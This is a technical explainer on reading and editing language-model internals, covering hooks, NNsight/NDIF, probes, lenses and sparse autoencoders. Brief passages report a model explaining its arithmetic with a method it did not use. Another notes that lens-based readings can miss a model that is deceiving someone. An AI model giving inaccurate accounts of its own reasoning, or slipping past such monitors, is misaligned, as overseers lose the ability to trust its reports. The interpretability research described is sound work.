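# Programmatic interfaces for reading and editing neural network internals

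## What is inside a network, and three ways to change what it does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of stored numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network's outputs fit the training data well enough. The trained network then uses them to turn inputs into outputs by arithmetic. A programmatic interface to the network's internals is software that gives another program access to the stored numbers and to the arithmetic while it runs. Researchers can use it to copy the network's intermediate results, overwrite some of them before the computation continues, or change the stored numbers themselves.

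People use these interfaces to find out why a network gave a bad answer and to change how it behaves. There are two older ways to change a language model's behaviour. Anyone can reword the prompt, and anyone with a copy of the model, some data and some computing power can train it further. An internal edit is worth making only if it has some advantage over both.

Most of the research is on language models, nearly all of which are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. So it helps to follow one prompt through a transformer before changing anything.

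### One prompt, from text to next word

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Given one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The example is convenient because the answer seems to need two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the word "Texas" is not in the prompt.

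The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the prompt "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into " em" and "powers". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and mixes in information about the token's position. The length depends on the model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 4,096 numbers per token for Meta's Llama 8B and 2,880 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

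This vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*. Every token has its own stream, which runs through all the layers of the model (32 in Llama 8B, 24 in GPT-OSS 20B). Each layer updates the stream twice, once with attention and once with an MLP, each time computing something from the current vector and adding the result back.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a head computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and each one before it. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger the share of its value in the head's output, and the shares add up to one. In the Dallas prompt, the residual stream of the last token, "is", starts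 with no information about Dallas, and only attention can bring it there.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. One matrix stretches the vector into a longer list, a simple non-linear function acts on every entry of that list, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length:

$$x \leftarrow x + g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The entries of $g$'s output are the network's neurons. Researchers, including Ferrando and colleagues, commonly interpret each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ as a pattern detector and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ as what the layer adds when that pattern is present.

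After the final layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The prediction uses the last token's vector because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, tokens can attend only backwards, so no other position has access to the entire prompt.

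Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the final scores are a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Ferrando and colleagues write it like this:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_0 + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector of the last token and $W_U$ is the unembedding. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one attention head contributed directly to the score of "Austin". A program can also add its own vector to the stream, just as the model's own parts do, and later layers will process it like any other addition.

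### Weights and activations

The walk-through involved two kinds of numbers. The *weights* are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. The *activations* are all the values the model computes for one input, including residual streams, attention shares and neuron values. The software normally discards them after the run.

The two differ greatly in number. GPT-OSS 20B has 20.9 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. Reading its residual stream once after each of the 24 layers gives 24 × 2,880 = 69,120 numbers per token.

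Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt leaves the weights the same but changes the activations from that token onward, and the answer becomes "Sacramento". The weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, which the model can use for any prompt, while only the activations represent the fact that this particular prompt concerns Texas.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and internal edits

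*Prompting* changes the input text and leaves the weights unchanged. Different text produces different activations, which produce different output. A prompt needs an instruction and perhaps a few examples, and its effect lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context.

*Fine-tuning* changes the weights by further training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, set out the standard version. Someone collects pairs of a context $x$ and a desired output $y$, for instance articles and their summaries. Training starts from the existing weights $\Phi_0$ and repeatedly nudges them in whatever way makes the desired outputs more probable:

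$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of the output. The result is a new set of weights $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, and $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as the model itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, that is 175 billion numbers for each task. (Other forms of fine-tuning use a reward for good outputs in place of the pairs.)

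Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to avoid storing all that. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. The layer then computes $W_0x + BAx$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. A square matrix in GPT-3 measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at a width of four hold about 98,000 between them. When Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the attention matrices, the file stored per task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, users can add $BA$ into $W_0$ so that the model runs as fast as the original, and subtract it later to recover $W_0$.

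The third way is to edit the internals directly, by having a program change either activations or weights. Changing activations during a run is called an *intervention*, or usually *steering* when the aim is to alter behaviour. Steering stops when the software stops applying it. A *weight edit* writes a calculated change into chosen weights without training the network, and it stays in that copy of the model until someone restores the old values.

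| Method | What it changes | How long it lasts | What it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | While the text is in the context | An instruction, perhaps examples | Delete the text |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all weights | Every run of the new copy | Training pairs or rewards | Reload the old weights |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to chosen weight matrices | While they are attached | Training pairs or rewards | Detach or subtract them |
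| Steering | Activations | While the software applies it | A direction or feature to change | Switch it off |
| Weight edit | Chosen weights | Every run of the edited copy | A method for finding where and what to write | Restore the saved values |

The "what it needs" entry for steering leaves out some of the work. Goodfire, a company that sold access to steering, called it "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning" in its November 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. That is fair for a customer who picks a ready-made feature from a list, but someone first had to produce the list. In this case, the features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that has to learn them from the model's activations. Goodfire also acknowledged that steering, unlike fine-tuning, cannot add knowledge that the model lacks.

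The methods in the table are more similar mathematically than they look. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts several of them into one formula. Take a part of the network that computes $Wx + b$, where $b$ is a fixed vector added to every output. Fine-tuning that part changes both $W$ and $b$, LoRA changes $W$, and steering amounts to a change in $b$ alone. An engineer could therefore make a constant steering vector permanent by adding it to $b$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes methods that resemble fine-tuning in another way, because they learn the activation change by gradient training.

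### Four operations

An interface to internals is any software that lets a user read or change a network's activations or weights. Most of these tools work through functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network runs. An ordinary text API allows none of this. The customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. A commercial fine-tuning service changes weights using examples from the customer, but it does not let the customer choose which weights to change.

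The Dallas experiment shows what the first two operations can add. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features, many of which have meanings people can recognise. When they read these features on the Dallas prompt, they found a group connected with Texas. That alone is weak evidence, since the substitute copies the real model imperfectly. So in the real model they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features collected from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the intermediate step matters to the answer, although they report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin exists alongside the two-step route.

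A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is more output text, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it did the sum, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method children learn in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

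Weights are harder for a language model to read than activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model could use a small network's weights alone to identify the game the network had learned to play. Given two other language models, one of them sycophantic (prone to flattering and agreeing with its user), it could not tell from the weights which one was sycophantic, but it could once it had access to their attention patterns, which are activations. Writing weights has similar limits so far. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that the best AI agents can write working control policies for small networks but cannot yet patch language models.

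### Concepts as directions

Access to 4,096 numbers is not much use to someone who does not know what they stand for. Single neurons are a poor guide, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The assumption that most tools make instead is the *linear representation hypothesis*: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The old illustration comes from vectors for single words, where the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed "male to female" vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the general idea as

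$$h = \sum_i c_i$$

so that an activation vector $h$ is simply the sum of one vector for each concept present.

If this holds, activations become easy to read and change. Measuring how far the activation vector extends along a concept's direction detects the concept. Adding more of that direction strengthens the concept, and subtracting it removes the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and models appear to represent far more concepts than that. The directions therefore have to overlap a little, so moving one slider should shift some others.

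*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places, and for relations such as country and capital. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims.

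Results can also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. In a 2023 experiment that Lee and colleagues discuss, Nanda and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, an existing network trained on move records of the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that look for a direction, to recover the board from the network's activations. Probes for "black or white" were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the first description would have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

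Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. They also distinguish representation from use. A feature is linearly represented at some place if a linear function of the activations there predicts it to within a stated error. The model uses that representation if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. A feature can be represented without being used, but much of the literature conflates the two. It is safest to treat the linear picture as a working assumption that is good enough to build tools on but needs checking each time.

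### What an edit has to show

One successful demonstration of an edit doesn't establish whether it does what the editor asked or only something that looks similar on the test, whether it works on untested inputs, or what else it changes. The swap from Texas to California worked, but Lindsey and colleagues had to make the edit stronger in some cases where the replacement was not a US state. They call their published examples success cases, and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody can tell from the answer "Sacramento" whether the model still answers questions about Houston correctly while the edit is in place.

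If all anyone wants is the output, this edit is no better than a prompt, because typing "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" also gets "Sacramento" and requires no access to the model's internals. The experiment was worth doing for what it revealed about the computation. An edit meant to change behaviour in a working product has to do better than a prompt or a training run, at a cost that someone is willing to pay.

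## How the software reaches inside a running model

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a Python library for building and training neural networks. A PyTorch model is a tree of parts called modules. Meta's Llama-3-8B, for example, is one module that contains 32 layer modules. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module, and these contain the weight matrices. During one run of the model on an input (a *forward pass*), the modules pass arrays of activations, called tensors, from one to the next. Nearly all the tools described below read or change those tensors as they enter or leave a module.

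### A plain PyTorch hook

A hook is a function a user writes and attaches to a module. PyTorch calls a *forward pre-hook* just before the module runs and gives it the module's inputs. It calls a *forward hook* just after the module runs and gives it the inputs and the output. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the original. If it returns nothing, the computation continues with the same tensor, including any entries the hook has overwritten. The hook stays attached until the user removes it.

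Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a short example. They run Llama-3-8B on the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 5. With a plain hook, the edit looks like this:

```python
def set_three(module, args):
    args[0][:, :, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 5

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(set_three)
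result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The module `down_proj` is the second matrix of the MLP, $W_{\text{out}}$. Its input holds one number per neuron, 14,336 of them for each token. The tensor `args[0]` has three dimensions (prompts, tokens and neurons), and the two colons select every prompt and every token. If neuron $i$ had the value $a_i$ and its row in $W_{\text{out}}$ is $w_i$, the hook changes each token's residual stream by

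$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (5 - a_i)\,w_i$$

The hook has therefore added a mixture of three fixed directions to the stream. The fifteen layers after this one process the result as usual, and the model now continues the prompt with "lie".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that the edit inverts the meaning of the output. In a January 2025 revision, they got "lie" again from the newer Llama-3.1-8B, this time by setting the same three neurons to 10 at the last token only. But both runs use the same prompt, and an edit that made "lie" more likely after any text would have given the same answer. The example is therefore weak evidence about what the neurons do, although it is good evidence that the software works.

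Plain hooks are enough for a small experiment. For a larger one, the user has to write a function for each place they want to read or edit, store the values in their own variables and remember to remove every hook. Hooks also reach only a module's inputs and outputs, not values calculated partway through its code, such as the attention weights in many attention modules. The user also needs a machine large enough to run the model.

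### How NNsight works

NNsight is the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built to make this easier. In its current form the same edit takes three lines:

```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, :, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 5
    scores = lm.output.logits.save()
```

The user writes as if the activations already existed, although the model has not run yet. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made this possible in the 2024 version as follows:

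1. NNsight goes through the tree of modules and wraps each one in an object with an `.input` and an `.output`.
2. When the code in the block uses one of these, NNsight supplies a placeholder. Indexing a placeholder or assigning to it calculates nothing and only adds a node to a graph of planned operations, the *intervention graph*.
3. In the example, the graph takes the input of `down_proj`, selects three neurons, writes 5 into them, takes the logits and keeps them.
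4. The user can have NNsight check the plan on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no contents. This catches a vector of the wrong length before the real model does any work.
5. When the block ends, NNsight removes operations whose results nothing uses and runs the rest in step with the model. The model runs up to `down_proj`, the edit happens, and the model continues.
6. NNsight discards all intermediate values except those the user marked with `.save()`.

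The graph connects to the model through getters, which take values out of the model's computation, and setters, which put values back in. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a program can read layer 10 and write the result into layer 20, but it cannot read layer 20 and change layer 10 in the same pass.

One block can also hold several prompts. In another example from the 2024 preprint, the program copies the activations for "Colosseum" in one prompt over those for "Louvre" in another, and the model then gives Rome as the Louvre's location. NNsight puts both prompts into one batch, so this edit, an example of activation patching, needs only one forward pass.

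NDIF (2025), the team behind the library, announced "no more proxies!" (its term for the placeholders) when it released a preview of version 0.5 in June 2025. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, the library now captures the source code of the block and runs it as ordinary Python in a separate thread. When that code needs a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches the layer, and a PyTorch hook then passes the real tensor to the thread. A program can now print a value partway through the run or use it to decide what to do next.

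The code now has to follow the order in which the model runs. A block that uses layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because layer 2 has already finished. A separate command, `scan`, still checks shapes. Some of the preprint's code no longer works. Its edit, `mlp.input[0][0][:, :, neurons] = 5`, was written when `.input` contained all of the module's arguments. `.input` is now only the first argument, so the two zeros select one token of one prompt, and the three indices after them cause an error.

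### Running the same code on a remote model

A model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, more than most university groups have. NNsight's developers therefore also run the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University that keeps large open models loaded for researchers to share. To run code there, the user adds `remote=True` to the `trace` line and leaves the rest unchanged.

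In the 2024 design, NNsight then *serialises* the intervention graph (writes it out as text in a standard format, JSON) and sends it to NDIF with the prompt. NDIF schedules the request on a machine that already has the model in memory. That machine rebuilds the graph, executes it together with the forward pass and returns the saved values. In the example above, NNsight sends three neuron numbers, a 5 and a short prompt, and receives one set of logits.

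Sharing a model is risky if users can run arbitrary code on it. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for the same purpose, allows arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and gives no direct access to the stored weights, so one researcher's experiment cannot interfere with another's. To test a change to the weights, a researcher has to imitate it by changing activations during their own request.

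In tests with Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 66 billion weights, remote execution on NDIF was faster than local execution from about 3 billion weights upward. Loading time on a local machine grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF required no loading but added a roughly constant communication delay.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over many contributors' computers. The two systems took about the same time for ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster for activation patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and then back.

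### Other libraries and what they trade away

NNsight works with any PyTorch model and keeps the names that the model's programmers chose. These names vary between models, so code written for GPT-2, whose layers are in `transformer.h`, fails on Llama, whose layers are in `model.layers`. Several libraries exist largely to address this problem.

TransformerLens gives access to a model's internals by reimplementing the model in a common form. All its models share the same names and hook points, which makes them easy to compare. But someone has to write an adaptation for every new architecture, and Dumas (2025) warns in *nnterp* that the rewritten model can differ slightly from the original numerically. That matters if the aim is to explain or repair the model people use.

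Dumas's library, nnterp, uses NNsight and adds standard names to models without changing their original code, so `model.layers_output[5]` means the same thing in more than 50 model variants. When nnterp loads a model, it also tests, for example, whether tensors have the expected shapes and whether interventions affect the output. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. Access to the attention shares is the most fragile part because it depends on variable names inside the code of Hugging Face, which publishes the library that most open models run in. A new release of that library can break this access.

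With pyvene, the user describes an intervention in a configuration and the library attaches the hooks. This suits experiments that repeat one kind of edit at many places, because the description is separate from the code that carries it out. An unusual edit is easier to write directly in NNsight, where the user can use all of PyTorch. Pyvene can also run as a layer on top of NNsight.

TDHook (Poupart, 2025) is meant for models other than single language models, such as image captioners and reinforcement learning networks, which may have several inputs and outputs. It builds on `tensordict`, a library for handling named groups of tensors. It has a getter-and-setter interface much like NNsight's and more than 25 ready-made methods. Poupart counts no ready-made methods in NNsight, pyvene or TransformerLens, though he says he picked the features in his comparison to highlight TDHook's strengths.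 TDHook needs about half the disk space of TransformerLens, partly because it contains less that is specific to transformers.

A complete study may load a model, record activations, select components, change them and measure the result, often with a different library for each stage. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) turns each stage into a step that declares which named results it needs and which it produces. Before each step, the program checks that the required results exist and have the right type. *MURANO* also gives parts of the model standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token.

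To test MURANO, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of two published studies. The first had identified directions in Llama-2-13B that separate true statements from false ones. Adding such a direction while the model read false statements closed 88% of the gap between its scores for "true" and "false", compared with 85% in the original study. When they subtracted the direction from true statements, the figures were 98% and 97%. The core code for one run took 10 programming statements in MURANO and 14 in NNsight. The second study examined the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Using MURANO, the researchers found the same three main heads, but one effect reported in the original study appeared in only two of them.

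MURANO runs on nnterp, which runs on NNsight, which runs on Hugging Face's code and PyTorch, so a change at any level can affect an experiment. MURANO also doesn't check that a step's result matches its declared type.

### What access costs in running time

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries in 2024 on a server with eight A100 GPUs, using a batch of 32 examples. One of the four, baukit, is a small collection of hook utilities and a forerunner of NNsight. *Attribution patching*, in the last row, uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. The times are in seconds.

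| Task | baukit | pyvene | NNsight | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, GPT-2 XL | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.114 |
| Activation patching, Gemma-7B | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.337 | – |
| Activation patching, Llama-3-70B | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 | – |
| Attribution patching, Llama-3-70B | 5.07 | 5.07 | 6.92 | – |

TransformerLens had a fault with multiple GPUs at the time. For activation patching on the largest model, the speed differences were negligible, presumably because the model's own arithmetic takes most of the time. NNsight took 36% longer than baukit for attribution patching, which touches every MLP layer and needs a backward pass. NNsight's own developers made these measurements before they replaced the placeholders with threads, so the results are a poor guide to the current version's speed.

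The January 2025 revision added loading times. Llama-3.1-8B took 20.6 seconds to load in TransformerLens and between 4.5 and 6 seconds in the other three, probably because TransformerLens first converts the weights to its common format. Activation patching then took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds in all four.

All of these tests used research code, which is slow to begin with. Companies that serve models to customers use engines such as vLLM, where hooks are hard to use. Such an engine can record the sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it without returning to Python, so a Python hook doesn't run during a replay. The operator has to either turn recording off, which loses some speed on every request, or build the edit into the recorded operations. The engine also mixes tokens from several customers' requests in one batch, so the tool has to track which rows belong to which request.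 In 2024 Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues listed vLLM among the systems that give no access to internals. NNsight has since gained a wrapper for vLLM, which NDIF documents for version 0.6.2.

Editing activations takes little computation. Steering one layer of GPT-OSS 20B means adding one vector per token, which is negligible beside the rest of the model's arithmetic. Reading activations can take far more resources because they have to be moved off the GPU and then stored or processed. At two bytes each, that model's 69,120 residual-stream numbers per token take up about 138 kilobytes. A billion tokens is a reasonable amount of text for training a sparse autoencoder, and would produce 138 terabytes of activations, or under 6 terabytes if only one layer is kept. Researchers who work with very large models therefore have good reason to choose their layers in advance or to process activations on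 the server, as NDIF does, and send back only a summary.

### Errors that produce no error message

A faulty edit that runs to the end and gives a plausible result is worse than a crash, because it is harder to notice. Two quick tests are worth running before any experiment. An edit of zero strength should leave the logits unchanged, and a very large edit should change them. If the large edit has no effect, the hook is probably not running, or the program is editing a copy that the model never uses.

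An edit can pass both tests and still be in the wrong place. Some modules return a single tensor, while others return a tuple, a short list whose first item is the tensor. Dumas reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library changed the layers of Llama and Qwen from tuples to tensors and caused silent bugs in many experiments. NNsight's documentation shows the same difference between versions. In the documentation for version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple, so `output[0]` means the activations for all prompts. In the documentation for version 0.8.4, the layer returns a plain tensor, so `output[0]` means the activations for the first prompt only. An old script that sets `output[0]` to zero still runs and is still correct for one prompt, but with a batch of 32 it edits only the first.

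Printing the tensor's shape exposes this error. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a researcher can confirm with arithmetic that the module is the right one. In a Llama model, the stream after a layer minus the stream before it should equal the attention output plus the MLP output, apart from rounding.

*Token positions* are just as easy to get wrong. In the Colosseum example, the program reads position 6 in one prompt and writes to position 5 in the other, because the two names split into different numbers of tokens. A program that used 6 for both would overwrite the word after "Louvre", and the patch might then appear to have little effect. Printing each token beside its index shows which position to use. Another test can be automated. Tokens attend only backwards, so an edit at position 5 must leave positions 0 to 4 exactly as they were in every layer.

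*Padding* causes a related problem. To process prompts of different lengths together, the software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens. Padding on the right puts a dummy in the last position of a short prompt, while padding on the left moves every real token in it to a higher index. Either way, an average over all positions includes the dummies. One can test for errors by running a few prompts one at a time and comparing their activations with those from the batch, which should agree to within rounding.

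Another error, specific to text generation, is to misjudge which tokens a hook edits. In its first pass, a model processes the whole prompt and caches the attention keys and values of every token. Each later pass processes only the newest token and takes the rest from the cache. A hook on the same module might therefore get a tensor with twelve positions the first time and tensors with one position after that. If the hook edits position 7, it acts only once, on the prompt. If it edits the last position, it acts on the final prompt token and then on each new token. Either may be intended, but they are different experiments, and the description "we added the vector at layer 16" fits both.

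The cache can also preserve an edit's effects after the user removes the hook, because it still holds keys and values that later layers computed from the edited activations. Conversely, a serving engine may reuse the cache from an earlier, unedited request with the same opening text, in which case the edit never reaches that part of the prompt. A simple check is to log the tensor's shape each time the hook runs. Generating ten tokens should produce ten entries, one for a long tensor and nine for short ones. A stricter test is to compare the answers with the cache on and off, with random sampling disabled in both runs. For this test, the edit has to refer to tokens by their absolute positions, because without a cache "the last position" is a different token in every pass and the earlier tokens lose their edits.

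*Fused kernels* are GPU programs that combine several operations for speed. A common one calculates attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of attention shares, so researchers can't read or replace them. To get the shares from nnterp, they have to switch to the slower standard implementation, eager attention. After the switch, the shares for each token should add up to one, and the final logits should be nearly the same as before. If the logits don't match, the researcher is studying a different computation from the one the model normally runs.

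*Quantisation* stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the activations throughout the model. A direction measured in the full-precision model may therefore fit the quantised one less well. The only reliable way to check is to run the same prompts on both versions and compare the direction's effects. Rounding can also erase a small edit, even in the common 16-bit format bfloat16. Near 100, bfloat16 can represent only steps of 0.5, so adding 0.2 to an entry of 100 gives 100 again. A researcher can detect this by saving the tensor before and after the edit and comparing the difference with the vector the program was supposed to add.

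Finally, if someone steers a model and forgets to remove the hook, their later measurements of the "unedited" model will be of the steered one. This invalidates the comparison that all the other tests depend on. They can check for this by running the same prompt at the start and end, with no edit either time, which should give identical logits.

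## Turning internal numbers into readings

A hook returns raw activations. A decoder turns them into something a person or another program can use, such as a probability, a list of words or a paragraph of English. Decoders differ in what someone has to supply beforehand and in how they fail.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector $h$ from a chosen layer and token and returns the probability that some property holds:

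$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The direction $w$ and the number $b$ come from training on labelled examples, say activations from 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 dishonest ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates a simpler method with an imaginary network of three neurons. The researcher runs the network on many texts about cats and averages the activations. The average, say [0.8, 0, 0.35], is the cat direction. With real models it is better to subtract the average over texts unrelated to cats, because activations usually have a large component that is the same for every text.

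Running a trained probe takes about 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the billions the model already performs. Most of the effort goes into producing the labels. A probe also detects only the property it was trained to detect, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

A worthless probe can easily look good. With 4,096 numbers per example, a linear probe can almost always separate up to 4,097 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training examples means very little. The probe has to be tested on new examples, preferably from a different source, because examples from the same source share incidental features.

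### Lenses that return words

The logit lens needs no labels. It takes the residual stream after a middle layer $\ell$ and applies the model's own last step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. With vectors written as columns,

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and $W_U$ the unembedding. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. On the Dallas prompt, one would hope to find "Texas" near the top somewhere in the middle of the model.

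This only works if the middle layers write concepts in the same coordinates as the last layer. Often they don't, and in early layers the top words tend to be gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They ask how a small change to $h_\ell$ at one token would change the final layer at that token and at every later one. To a first approximation the answer is a matrix of derivatives, which they average over positions and over a thousand prompts:

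$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The averaging matters because a derivative from a single prompt mixes the vector's general effect on what the model tends to output with effects specific to that prompt.

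The top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, the J-lens shows "halfway" and "done" along the way. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model has to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the readings contain 9 and then 7. When the model is given fabricated search results, its readings include "fake", "fraud" and "injection", whether or not it later mentions any suspicion.

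Each word in the vocabulary has one J-lens direction per layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all the vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions with positive weights. They vary the number of directions allowed. They regard the J-space as a kind of shared workspace, holding what the model could report and reason with. By Dehaene and colleagues' account, it explains less than 10% of the variance of the activations in any layer and holds about 25 active words at a time, many of them aspects of the same idea. According to Anthropic's short description of the work, Claude could still chat normally when the researchers blocked its J-space, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

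The 10% figure means that the list is short enough to read, but that most of what the model computes never appears on it. For example, models count the characters in a line to place line breaks, but this count stays outside the J-space unless the task calls for it. If the J-lens doesn't show "deceive", the model is not poised to say that word, but it may still be deceiving someone. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the basic lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

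### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary. The encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the vector from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training usually minimises

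$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term rewards a faithful copy, and the right-hand term pushes most strengths to zero. Some versions instead keep only the few largest strengths. The result approximates $h$ as a sum of a few directions, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ per active feature, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests.

The output is a list such as "feature 8054, strength 3.2", and somebody still has to find out what feature 8054 is. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has an entry for that number in a dictionary of about 65,000 features for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A small Gemini model labelled the feature "creative and technical roles". The usual procedure is to give a language model texts on which the feature is active and have it guess what they have in common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research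 group, estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Each label costs less than a tenth of a cent to produce and is a guess that needs testing. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection. Different teams also produced different dictionaries for the same model. A useful control is to train the same kind of autoencoder on a network with random weights. Features that look meaningful there cannot reflect anything the network learned, and the usual aggregate scores distinguish poorly between trained and random networks.

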